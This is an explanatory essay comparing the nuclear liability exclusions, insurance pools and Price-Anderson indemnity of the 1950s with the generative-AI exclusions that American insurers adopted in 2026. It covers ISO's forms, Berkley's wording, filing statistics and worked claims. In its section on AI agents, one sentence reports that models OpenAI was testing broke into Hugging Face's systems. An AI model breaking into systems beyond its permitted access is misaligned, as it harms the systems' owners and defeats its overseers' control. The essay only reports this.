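# The nuclear exclusion clauses of the 1950s as a precedent for generative-AI insurance exclusions

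## Why nuclear power did not fit ordinary insurance

In the late 1950s, American insurers excluded the hazards of nuclear reactors from their ordinary policies and insured them through industry pools, and the federal government promised to pay for losses above what the pools could cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative-AI losses from ordinary business liability policies. How well the nuclear exclusions serve as a precedent for the AI ones depends on why insurers acted in the 1950s and in what order.

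Most American businesses insure against injury, property damage and certain other harms to third parties with a standard contract called a commercial general liability (CGL) policy. An exclusion removes a stated kind of loss from a policy's cover. Insurers often add one by endorsement, a form attached to the policy that changes its terms, so they can drop a risk without rewriting the whole contract. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, to pass part of their risk to other companies, many of them abroad. Capacity is the most that insurers together will put at risk on one customer or event. Accumulation is the build-up of losses from a single cause across many policies, as when one storm damages ten thousand houses. A pool is a group of insurers that jointly cover one kind of risk, each taking a fixed share.

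### The shortage of capacity

Until 1954 the federal government held a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and run reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act's drafters knew that liability for accidents would be a problem. Green (1973), a former lawyer in the AEC's general counsel's office, recalls in *Nuclear Power* a tacit understanding that nobody would raise the matter while the bill was before Congress, in case public alarm sank it. Industry executives met to discuss liability within weeks of the signing. Uncertainty over who would bear the cost of an accident then slowed private companies' entry into the field, according to Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*.

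Liability underwriters soon received serious inquiries for limits (the most a policy will pay) of $50 million to $100 million, according to Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, a 1959 paper for casualty actuaries. At the time, a $5 million limit was a big piece of business and a $10 million limit was a major operation. Butler guessed that the whole liability market, American and foreign, could provide $20 million or less for any one customer. In 1956 testimony cited by Green, insurers told Congress that they might raise $50 million to $65 million for a reactor, four times the largest liability policy previously available to a single American plant. The earlier maximum was therefore about $12 million to $16 million.

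Insurers usually cope with large losses by spreading them over many similar customers and many years. With reactors, they had only a handful of customers and no record of losses from private operation, and one accident could injure people and contaminate land across a whole region.

### The Brookhaven study and the price of cover

For some time nobody wanted to give a figure for that accident. At a 1956 hearing, Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and Charles Haugh, a witness for the casualty insurers, realized that they had probably both seen the same confidential estimate. Anderson then gave the figure of $5 billion anyway and described its basis as "a composite of a hundred guesses."

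The committee asked for something firmer, and the AEC turned to its Brookhaven National Laboratory. For the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, published in March 1957, the Brookhaven staff calculated the effects of the worst accidents that a typical power reactor with a heat output of 500 megawatts could have. Estimated deaths ranged from none to 3,400, injuries from none to 43,000, and property damage from about $500,000 to $7 billion. Butler points out that this entire range describes the complete meltdown of a big reactor. Green warns that the top figures rest on combinations of circumstances that knowledgeable experts thought incredible.

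Estimates of the odds of an accident were even vaguer. Some of the experts consulted declined to give a number, while others gave figures from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* traces the official estimate to a poll of experts and records the AEC's admission that nobody knew the exact probability "or will ever know" it.

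An insurer normally begins with the expected loss, meaning the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost. Suppose that every serious accident is the worst one and does $7 billion of property damage:

- at odds of one in 100,000, the expected cost is $7 billion ÷ 100,000, or $70,000 per reactor per year;
- at odds of one in a billion, it is $7.

This assumption is too pessimistic, since most accidents would cost less. But dropping it doesn't help, because the underwriter then has to guess the spread of costs as well as the odds of an accident. Two insurers could have cited the same study to support premiums that differed by a factor of ten thousand, so the study could not justify any particular premium.

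The insurers instead based their price on what banks charged for stand-by loans, where the bank promises money and may never have to lend it. Butler gives the going rate as a quarter to a half of one percent a year, which on $60 million (the sum the insurers eventually offered) comes to between $150,000 and $300,000. Their actual quotations for that limit ran from $30,500 a year for the least hazardous nuclear facilities to $364,000 for a large power reactor. At the most pessimistic odds in circulation, an accident that used up the whole $60 million had an expected cost of only $600 a year. Smaller, likelier accidents would add to that, but probably not enough to close the gap. The premium mostly paid for the capital that the insurers had to keep ready. Butler, who was defending these prices, described the method as "flying by the seat of your pants." A plan devised mainly for tax reasons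 would reduce what policyholders paid in the end, because the insurers would hold unspent loss money for ten years and then begin returning it to them.

### How the pools raised $60 million

The AEC appointed a group of leading property and liability insurers to study the problem. They visited government reactors, took briefings from AEC staff, and concluded that only pools could raise enough money. Insurers then formed two liability pools, divided by type of ownership. Stock companies, which belong to shareholders, formed the Nuclear Energy Liability Insurance Association (NELIA), and mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders, formed the Mutual Atomic Energy Reinsurance Pool.

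NELIA's organisers wrote to every stock company listed in a standard directory as selling miscellaneous liability insurance, and asked each one that joined to commit at least $25,000 per risk. By 1959 NELIA had 141 members and offered $46.5 million on any one plant. The mutual pool had 105 members and offered $13.5 million. Both could have offered slightly more, but they held back the excess as a cushion against members leaving and to keep the total at a round $60 million, which witnesses had already cited many times before Congress.

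The sum was frightening for the industry as a whole, but each company could tolerate its share because it was liable only for its own percentage. Butler put the members' own contribution at about 70% of capacity, with reinsurers supplying the rest, so the average member of the two pools stood to lose roughly $170,000 on a single plant. The pools also reinsured each other on every American risk, so a utility that bought from either was in effect buying from both. NELIA took 77.5% of each risk and the mutuals took 22.5%, in line with the capacity each brought.

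Members had to place every "nuclear facility" (reactors and the other more dangerous installations) in the pool, and they gave up the right to insure any themselves. Butler explains the rule by the "ancient and unhappy history" of earlier pools that American casualty insurers had set up for risks they disliked, which were optional and lost money. He does not say why they lost money, but the cause was presumably adverse selection, in which companies that are free to choose keep their good risks and pass on their bad ones. Insurers who expected the same again would not have committed large sums, and Butler judged that an optional pool could never have reached the capacity that reactors needed.

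### Why the reinsurers wanted an exclusion

The pools still needed the reinsurers' 30%, but accumulation became the obstacle. Suppose a reinsurer held a share of the pool's cover on one reactor and a share of the ordinary liability business of fifty American insurers. If the reactor failed, victims would sue the utility, the designer, the builder and the valve manufacturer. The pool would pay for the utility, the other defendants' ordinary policies would pay for them, and the reinsurer would owe part of every payment. It could not know its total beforehand because it could not tell which of the fifty insurers' customers had once supplied a reactor.

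Butler calls this "doubling up". Pool members faced it too, since each had a share in the pool and a book of ordinary policies, and he says they were unwilling to accept it. The reinsurers were far more exposed. To remove the pooled risk from ordinary policies, companies that joined the pools added a nuclear exclusion to the liability policies they sold and accepted a matching exclusion in the reinsurance they bought. The reinsurers could then commit a known sum to the pools, because their ordinary business no longer covered reactors.

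The arrangement also affected insurers outside the pools. Reinsurers began inserting the exclusion in all their contracts, so an outside company that kept covering reactors under its ordinary policies would probably have had no reinsurance for that risk. Butler thought it almost certain that outsiders were using the exclusion too. A few hundred insurers adopted much the same clause at about the same time, partly because they feared reactors and partly to protect a limit on their total commitment. That limit would not have held if the same accident could also lead to claims under their ordinary policies.

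### The separate pools for property

A reactor accident would also wreck the reactor, a loss that falls under property insurance. Early plants were worth $20 million to $25 million, and companies soon planned others worth more than $75 million, according to McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, a 1968 sequel to Butler's paper. Stock companies therefore formed a second pool in 1956, the Nuclear Energy Property Insurance Association, with 189 original members and $50 million of capacity. The mutual pool handled both liability and property insurance and added $10 million of property capacity. Together, the pools offered $60 million for liability and $60 million for property, so insurers could lose $120 million in one occurrence. By 1966 they could lose $148 million.

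The liability pools covered only the nuclear hazard and left other accidents, such as a visitor's fall on the stairs, to the plant's ordinary policy. The property pools considered the same division but abandoned it. McClure explains that if a reactor building exploded, investigators might be unable to tell whether an ordinary explosion had released the radiation or a nuclear fault had caused the explosion, and two insurers would each say the other was liable. The property pools therefore sold a single policy covering all risks except those listed.

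Foreign reinsurers, some as far away as Argentina, India and Japan, supplied about a third of the American pools' capacity by 1968. When McClure wrote, the pools were again looking for more capacity and were unsure of finding it, because mergers had cancelled some members' commitments and the world's reinsurance market had shrunk.

### The order of events

In 1955 insurers and reactor companies were still describing the problem, and the main liability exclusion came into use only in 1958. Short accounts often date the whole episode to "1955 to 1957", but both dates are misleading.

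| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1954 | The Atomic Energy Act opens reactors to private companies |
| Spring 1956 | Insurers adopt the constitutions of the liability pools |
| May and June 1956 | Congress holds its first hearings on a federal indemnity |
| March 1957 | NELIA binds its first risk; the AEC publishes the Brookhaven study |
| 2 September 1957 | The Price-Anderson Act becomes law and adds a federal indemnity above the private insurance |
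| 1 March 1958 | Insurers begin attaching the broad nuclear exclusion to business liability policies |
| 1 June 1958 | Insurers begin attaching a shorter version to family automobile and personal liability policies |

McClure found some form of nuclear exclusion on almost all kinds of policy by 1968, but the evidence does not show when fire and other property policies first included one.

A manufacturer's ordinary policy stopped covering reactor accidents only after the pools had been selling cover for a year and the federal indemnity had been law for six months. For about a year, then, the doubling up of cover that everyone feared was possible. The danger was probably small, since most reactors in private hands were research machines of very low power, and the first large power reactors were not due to start until 1960.

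### Whether insurers refused to cover nuclear power

In 1955, an industry witness told the Joint Committee that insurance companies had "thus far not been willing or able" to write the risk. A year later, the insurers were offering Congress $50 million to $65 million of coverage. Green adds that they had a commercial motive, since they did not want a government scheme to freeze them out of a potentially lucrative business. A common account says that private insurers refused nuclear power outright and left the government to step in. This was close to true in 1955, and the account may derive from such testimony.

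The government planned around their offer. AEC minutes on the proposed legislation describe federal protection as an addition to whatever private sources could supply. In the final Act, Congress required operators of the largest reactors to carry "the maximum amount available from private sources" before any federal money applied.

The pools' early business fits even less well with the story that insurers refused nuclear risk. The AEC's temporary rules let operators of small reactors carry as little as $250,000 in insurance, so the pools had $60 million in coverage to sell and hardly anyone was required to buy much of it. Butler complains that their first customers needed about as much insurance as many people carried on their cars. He says the pools might have closed then if they had not promised Congress to cover the big reactors still to come.

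No member of the pools would insure a reactor alone, and the pools together would not cover more than $60 million, which was less than one percent of Brookhaven's worst case. Reactor companies considered that too little. The chairman of Commonwealth Edison, a Chicago utility, told Congress that he saw no sound basis for risking the company's solvency on a catastrophe, however remote. General Electric, one of the two main suppliers of reactors, said it would leave the business unless Congress passed something like the Price-Anderson bill. The insurers had never opposed a federal indemnity above their own layer. The dispute was over who should cover the first $60 million, which the insurers wanted to cover themselves.

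## What the nuclear exclusion removed and what replaced it

Insurers continued to cover some losses involving radiation. For most businesses, the nuclear exclusion applied only where a pool, a reactor operator or the federal government had already agreed to pay. The companies that lost their ordinary cover outright were mainly those that ran nuclear installations or handled spent fuel and waste.

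### The wording of the clause

Butler prints the full clause for business policies, known as the broad form, in a revision that insurers were about to file in 1959. McClure quoted nearly identical wording in 1968. "The insured" is the person or company the policy protects.

The clause began with losses for which money was available elsewhere. An ordinary policy did not apply in any of these situations:

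- The insured also had protection under a policy from the American or Canadian nuclear pools. This held even if earlier claims had used up that policy.
- Federal law required someone to carry financial protection for the loss, meaning insurance or other proof of means to pay. This wording dealt with operators that might set aside their own money instead of going to the pools.
- The insured was entitled to an indemnity, or promise of payment, from the federal government. This mattered most to suppliers of government sites such as the Oak Ridge laboratory, where the government planned to give an indemnity with no pool policy beneath it.

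Butler thinks the condition about pool insurance is perhaps the most important paragraph in the clause. A pool policy sold to a reactor operator covered everyone who might be liable for an accident at the reactor. A company could therefore lose its ordinary cover because of a policy somebody else had bought, but that policy also covered the company.

The clause also removed coverage for first aid and medical payments for injuries from nuclear facilities. Insurers normally made these payments whether or not the insured was liable, and first aid had no monetary limit. After a catastrophe, insurers might have owed them under every liability policy in the area.

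Other losses were excluded whether or not anyone else would pay. An ordinary policy never covered the operator of a "nuclear facility" for nuclear damage, or anyone who handled spent fuel or reactor waste. Facilities included reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, waste sites, and fuel factories that held more than 25 grams of plutonium or 250 grams of uranium-235, thresholds well below what a chain reaction needs. Pool members had promised to insure these same risks only through the pools.

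Ordinary policies also did not cover a supplier's liability for nuclear damage to the facility itself. The property pools already insured the facility, and the liability pools wanted to reserve their money for claims by the public.

Butler remarks that the clause could have been much shorter if its drafters had not wanted to leave so much in place. Ordinary policies still covered:

- the mining and refining of uranium and thorium, up to the point of enrichment;
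- radioactive isotopes used in medicine, research and industry, including their disposal;
- the possession of enriched uranium or plutonium, and the processing of very small amounts;
- suppliers to American and Canadian facilities who had no pool insurance, financial protection or federal indemnity to fall back on, except for damage to the facility.

The exclusion followed the hazard quite closely. A laboratory that used cobalt as its source of gamma rays kept its ordinary cover, but one that used a spent fuel element had to get cover from the nuclear insurance pools, because a break in the element's metal casing could release extremely toxic material.

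Family car and personal liability policies carried only the condition about pool insurance. McClure explains that insurers left out the other conditions because they thought a household so unlikely to cause a nuclear accident.

### Price-Anderson as Congress passed it

The exclusion left few gaps at reactors because the Price-Anderson Act required replacement cover there. An operator had to provide financial protection as a condition of its licence. The AEC promised to pay up to $500 million of liability above that amount. This indemnity protected the operator and "any other person who may be liable", so the pools had to write their policies just as broadly. The Act also capped the total liability of everyone it protected at $500 million plus the required financial protection. If claims exceeded the cap, a court would divide the money among the victims.

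The largest reactors had to carry the pools' full $60 million, but the AEC needed a formula quickly for smaller ones. It applied the full amount at 400,000 thermal kilowatts (roughly 100,000 kilowatts of electricity), divided $60 million by that capacity to get a rate of $150 per thermal kilowatt, and set a minimum of $250,000.

- A reactor of 400,000 kilowatts needed 400,000 × $150, or $60 million. The cap on liability was $560 million.
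- A reactor of 1,000 kilowatts came out at 1,000 × $150, or $150,000, which the minimum raised to $250,000. The cap was $500.25 million.

The small reactor had 1/400 of the larger one's power and needed 1/240 of the insurance, but its cap was only 11% lower because federal money made up nearly all of it.

Channelling means directing the cost of an accident to one party. Most international treaties use legal channelling. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, for example, only the operator is legally liable, with narrow exceptions, so victims generally cannot sue a supplier. The United States uses what lawyers call economic channelling, in which victims may sue a supplier and win, but the operator's insurance and any indemnity pay the judgment. The United States kept this system when it later joined a separate treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. The American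 Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* explains that the treaty contains a "grandfather" provision for the American law.

Because American suppliers could still be sued, their ordinary policies would have had to pay for a nuclear loss unless they excluded it.

### Four cases

Suppose a valve failed inside an American power reactor and the radiation harmed people nearby. They could sue the valve's manufacturer, but its ordinary policy would not pay, because the operator's pool policy covered the manufacturer too. If claims used up the pool policy, the federal indemnity took over, and the manufacturer's own insurer still owed nothing. McClure contrasts this with a faulty valve on the plant's gas tank. If the tank exploded without releasing radiation, the manufacturer's ordinary policy would pay.

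The valve maker could be much worse off at a fuel factory. The AEC did not indemnify fuel factories, and their owners could buy as little as $250,000 of pool insurance. Because that policy also covered the valve maker, the exclusion removed the valve maker's ordinary cover for the accident, even after the $250,000 had been paid out. If the factory had bought no pool insurance, the valve maker's own policy would have paid for injuries and for damage beyond the site. Some suppliers, who were used to carrying $10 million to $20 million of cover, asked the pools for their own policies. The pools agreed but limited their total commitment at any one site. Butler admits that early claims could exhaust this total and leave other suppliers with no insurance.

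The property pools paid the owner for damage to the reactor itself and gave up their right to recover the money from suppliers. The owner could still sue suppliers for its deductible or lost income, and McClure reports that suppliers could not insure against such a claim.

A hospital using isotopes kept its ordinary liability cover because it did not count as a nuclear facility, and its used isotopes did not count as waste because they had not come from a nuclear facility. Its property policy excluded contamination, but fire insurers sold an endorsement that paid to clean up a spill if the material was on the hospital's own premises and no reactor or reactor fuel was there. Insurers could cover such a spill because it would not lead to claims under thousands of other policies.

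An airline whose plane hit a reactor was the standard example of someone liable by chance. The operator's pool policy and the federal indemnity covered the airline's liability for the nuclear damage. But McClure found that in 1968 aircraft liability was the only kind of liability insurance without a nuclear exclusion. The airline's own insurers might therefore have owed money for the same damage as the pool, which the exclusions were meant to prevent. This gap may since have closed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

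A household near the plant faced the biggest change. Its homeowner's policy excluded losses caused directly or indirectly by nuclear reaction, radiation or contamination, but still covered a fire that a nuclear reaction had started. If fallout made the house uninhabitable, the family had to claim against the reactor operator instead of its own insurer.

That claim was harder to win than an ordinary fire insurance claim, because a fire insurer pays its own customer whoever was at fault, while a liability insurer pays only if someone it covers is legally responsible. In 1957 the family might have had to prove negligence. From 1966, Congress let the AEC require operators and insurers to waive defences based on fault after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". An accident qualified only if it released substantial radiation beyond the site and did substantial damage there, for instance by killing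 or hospitalising ten people. After a smaller accident, the family still had to prove its case in the ordinary way. The insurers accepted this compromise but had refused a general rule of liability without fault, fearing that it would spread to other dangerous industries.

### How the industry replaced the federal indemnity

When the pools raised their liability limit to $74 million in 1966, Congress cut the federal indemnity to $486 million, which kept the total at $560 million. *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the section of the U.S. Code that contains most of the Price-Anderson Act, still includes this offset. Each dollar of required financial protection above $60 million reduces the indemnity by a dollar, so the indemnity disappears once the required protection reaches $560 million.

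Private insurance alone would have taken a long time to replace the federal indemnity. In 1975 Congress added a layer in which the owners of large reactors insure one another. If an accident at any large reactor costs more than that site's private insurance covers, every owner must pay a share of the excess. These payments are called retrospective premiums because owners owe them only after an accident. They count as financial protection, so the federal indemnity for large reactors shrank as the new layer grew, and the indemnity eventually ended. The liability cap then rose with the protection. In 1988 Congress raised it from about $715 million to $7.3 billion, according to Brown.

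| | 1957 | 1966 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $74 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | none | none | $15.0 billion |
| Federal indemnity | $500 million | $486 million | none |
| Cap on liability | $560 million | $560 million | $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with surcharge |

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), operators in 2025 owed up to $158 million for each of 95 large reactors, plus a 5% surcharge if claims exceeded the normal total. That total changes by $158 million whenever a reactor joins or leaves the scheme. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors and describes plans to restart three closed ones.

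No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take seven annual payments. If valid claims exceed a year's collections, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ask Congress to advance the difference or, with Congress's approval, borrow it from the Treasury, and the owners later repay it with interest. For large reactors, the government therefore now lends money below the cap instead of paying for damage.

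The original federal indemnity survives for reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity. Power reactors of that size carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of private insurance, and the government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. A separate indemnity covers contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites.

Congress extended the Act in 2024, and it now expires on 31 December 2065. Brown, writing in 2021, and a 2019 fact sheet from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, give the earlier expiry date of the end of 2025. Expiry would affect only new reactors. When the regulator's authority to cover new plants lapsed for about two years in total between 2002 and 2005, existing plants kept their protection.

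### What happens above the cap

If damage exceeds the $16.3 billion liability cap, victims have no automatic right to compensation for the excess. Under the U.S. Code, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission surveys the damage and reports to Congress. Once a court finds that liability may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggestions for raising the money, and at least one plan for full compensation. A plan takes effect only if Congress approves it, and the Senate has 60 days of session to do so.

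The statute commits Congress to do whatever it decides is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". But it sets aside no funds, and a later Congress could decide to pay little. Congress could also tax reactor owners, which the Act expressly allows.

### Three Mile Island and the limits of the record

The Act's largest test came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The pools opened a local office within three days and, by 2 April, had advanced money to 2,400 people. They eventually paid about $1.2 million to 3,170 evacuees and $92,000 for lost wages. In 1981 they settled a group of lawsuits by paying $20 million for economic harm to businesses and individuals within 25 miles and $5 million for a public health fund. The last litigation ended in 2003. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the pools spent a total of about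 $71 million. The American Nuclear Society's breakdown through 1997 lists $42 million in settlements and $28 million in expenses.

This is good evidence that the pools can handle thousands of small claims quickly, but it shows very little about how the system would handle a catastrophe. The accident used about half of the $140 million of private insurance then available, and no accident since has triggered the retrospective premiums. Nobody knows how readily the owners of 95 reactors would pay $158 million per reactor, perhaps while regulators had shut some of those reactors for inspection.

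The absence of a catastrophe also cannot establish how likely one is. Even 100 reactors running for 60 years would give only 6,000 reactor-years of experience. The 1957 odds of one in 100,000 per reactor-year imply 0.06 major accidents over that period, and odds of one in a billion imply practically none, so no catastrophe is the expected result under either estimate.

The sums might also be too small. Reactor owners' studies cited by the American Nuclear Society estimate the off-site cost of a severe accident at between $6 billion and $57 billion. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that the combined cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

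### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics say the Act subsidises nuclear power by sparing the industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Early writers from the insurance business largely agreed, though they approved of the Act. McClure called the indemnity "in effect a subsidy", and Butler thought the industry could not grow without some government "subsidy or protection".

Prices from the period support them. The Act set the indemnity fee at $30 a year per thousand thermal kilowatts, or $12,000 a year for a 400,000-kilowatt reactor. The pools never charged a power reactor less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, so $500 million of cover at their lowest rate would have cost $500,000 a year. The pools later refunded about two-thirds of their 1958 premiums because claims were so few. Even after a similar refund, private cover would have cost more than ten times the federal fee, if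 anyone could have supplied it.

Large reactors no longer have the indemnity, so the dispute over them is now about the liability cap. If an accident cost $57 billion, about $40 billion would have to be paid by the victims or by whomever Congress chose to charge.

Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a guaranteed fund and spares them years of litigation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress in 2021 that this was "a valuable public benefit", and the Department of Energy (2023) defends its indemnity for contractors as cost-effective. These advantages are real, but the Act is still a subsidy. The low cost to taxpayers so far is weak evidence for the supporters' case, because a guarantee against rare disasters costs nothing until one happens. The American Nuclear Society adds that the government also insures against floods and bank failures and that the law limits liability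 for oil spills, but these examples show only that other activities receive similar support.

A better reply, from Brown, is that a very large accident would probably bankrupt the company responsible and leave victims unpaid, so unlimited liability might be worth little to them. The retrospective premiums offer victims much more than most single operators could pay. But the cap also protects suppliers, some of which have large assets, and Congress could have kept the shared fund while letting victims sue for the rest. The nuclear industry still regards the limits as a prerequisite for building new reactors, which suggests that they are worth a good deal to it. Estimating their value would require the odds of an accident costing more than $16 billion, which are hardly better known than the odds the insurers wanted in 1957.

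## What the generative-AI exclusions remove

Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, wrote the standard exclusions for generative AI. Most American liability insurers base their policies on ISO's forms. ISO published the exclusions in July 2025 for use from January 2026, and each insurer can add them to a policy, write its own version or ignore them.

Until then, business liability policies rarely mentioned AI. Insurers call cover silent when a policy neither includes nor excludes a risk by name. If a company's bad advice injured a customer, its CGL policy would respond in the same way whether an employee or a chatbot had given the advice. PropertyCasualty360, a trade publication that prints the new forms in full, presents them as clarifying that ISO's policies were never written with this exposure in mind, but concedes that attaching one will generally reduce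 coverage. Lawyers for policyholders take the new exclusions as evidence that older policies cover AI. *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (Crawford, 2026) argues that they are a strong sign that insurers read the old wording that way.

### The three ISO forms

A standard CGL policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", a group of harms that includes defamation, invasion of privacy and misuse of someone else's advertising ideas. ISO's three forms remove different pieces:

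- CG 40 47, the full exclusion, removes generative-AI losses from both Coverage A and Coverage B.
- CG 40 48, the advertising-injury exclusion, removes them from Coverage B only.
- CG 35 08, the products exclusion, removes injury and property damage from a separate coverage part for products and completed operations. This part pays for harm that goods cause after sale, or that a contractor's work causes after the job is finished.

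The operative text, about a line long, excludes coverage for the listed harm "arising out of" generative AI. ISO defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". Its examples are written text, pictures, sound, video and code, but the list is not exhaustive.

This definition clearly covers chatbots and image generators, but it is less clear whether it covers systems that sort or predict. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a miscalibrated vision system on a production line that passes a whole run of defective parts. The system learns from data, but it only marks parts as good or bad. An insurer could argue that each mark is a "response", and the manufacturer could reply that nobody would ordinarily call an inspection camera generative.

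The words "arising out of" determine how large a part the AI must play. Courts usually require only a causal connection, according to Crawford, so the AI need not be the main cause. The forms set no minimum for AI's share of the work and make no exception for output that a person has checked. A contractor might use AI for one estimate and do the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could still apply, according to a researcher at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage cited in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026).

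Courts also limit exclusions in several ways, according to *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, an article on Policyholder Pulse, a law blog for policyholders. They read exclusions narrowly and against the insurer, and some have upheld cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. If any claim in a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit. Courts also resist exclusions so broad that they "swallow" the cover a customer has paid for, and that argument should get stronger as AI spreads through ordinary work.

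No leading case had tested the AI wording by July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The exclusion probably applies if an AI's arithmetic error causes a wall to collapse, but probably doesn't if the AI only drafted the invoices and did nothing to cause the collapse. Most disputes will be about cases between these two.

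### Berkley's wider wording

W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints it in full. The exclusion bars claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, no matter who used it.

Berkley's definition includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The inspection camera would fall within it, and so might software that companies used long before chatbots. The word "alleged" widens the exclusion further, since an insurer could refuse cover because a plaintiff claims that AI was involved. The exclusion also applies to a company's failure to detect AI content made by others, its lack of an AI policy, its public statements about AI, and the cost of answering a regulator's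 demands about AI risks.

Berkley wrote this exclusion for different policies from ISO's. It applies to directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which covers managers sued over how they ran the company, errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes, and cover for people who manage benefit plans. A business could therefore have ISO's full exclusion on its CGL policy and Berkley's on its E&O policy, and lose both its ordinary cover and one of the most likely substitutes.

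### How many insurers use the exclusions

Insurers generally have to file new policy wording with state regulators. More than 60 property and casualty insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, filed AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

In April the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests. At about the same time, Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, gave an approval rate of just over 41% and a refusal rate of less than 1%. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents, summarises Insuraviews' findings. The approval rates probably differ because Insuraviews counted filings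 still awaiting a decision. When regulators did object, their reasons included overly broad wording and missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI.

A larger number, 2,369, comes from Trades Coverage, which searched filings in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Rosanes reports that it found 4,078 state-level records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files one form in 40 states would presumably produce 40 records, so the number of records is not the number of insurers or policies. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), refers to the records as policies.

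All these figures measure permission to exclude, not use of the exclusions. Big "I" calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer might use only for its riskiest customers, or never. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write ISO's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Before the forms took effect, a founder of the start-up Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but Testudo was about to sell replacement cover.

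Later reports suggest that adoption is growing but uneven. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through CGL and E&O policies, and most customers had not checked theirs. Some businesses may lose only part of their cover, because about 40% of the generative-AI exclusions in Insuraviews' data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the ordinary policy.

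ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Most current agents run on models that write text and code, so the existing definition probably includes them. A separate form would let an insurer exclude agents but still cover chatbots. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CSIS cites an industry estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent cover that nobody had priced.

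Some in the industry are uneasy about going further. In October John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

### Three claims

The table shows how ISO's forms would affect three claims, assuming that a court finds the AI helped to cause the harm.

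| Claim | Full exclusion (CG 40 47) | Advertising-injury exclusion (CG 40 48) | Products exclusion (CG 35 08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's chatbot defames a competitor | Removes cover | Removes cover | No effect |
| A builder is hurt following an AI-drafted plan | Removes cover | No effect | No effect while the work is under way |
| A product containing a bought-in model injures its user | Removes cover under a CGL policy | No effect | Removes cover under a separate products part |

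If a retailer's chatbot told customers that a rival sells counterfeit goods, the rival's defamation claim would normally fall under Coverage B. The retailer could hardly deny that AI caused the harm, because the chatbot composed the statement. The exclusion would probably still apply if the retailer had bought the chatbot from someone else, according to *The AI Coverage Gap*, a guide to the forms by the law firm Lathrop GPM. The retailer might turn to a media liability policy, which covers harm from published material, or to technology E&O insurance. But an E&O policy with Berkley's exclusion would not cover the claim, because the exclusion names content created with AI.

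In the second case, a contractor uses AI to draft a plan for temporary supports. The supports collapse and injure a subcontractor's employee, who sues the contractor. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's guide, gives a similar example and warns that the insurer may invoke the exclusion even if staff reviewed and approved the drawing. If the employee also alleges poor site supervision, the contractor could argue that its insurer must defend the whole suit. The subcontractor would normally have workers' compensation insurance, which pays for medical care and part of lost wages regardless of fault. An engineer's professional liability policy might cover the design error, unless it too excludes AI.

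A manufacturer might sell a heater with a voice assistant that runs on another company's language model. If the assistant tells an owner to cover a vent, the heater could start a fire. The products exclusion amends only the separate products part, although short descriptions of it suggest that it applies to such cases generally. If the manufacturer's product cover is instead inside its CGL policy, the full exclusion removes cover for the fire.

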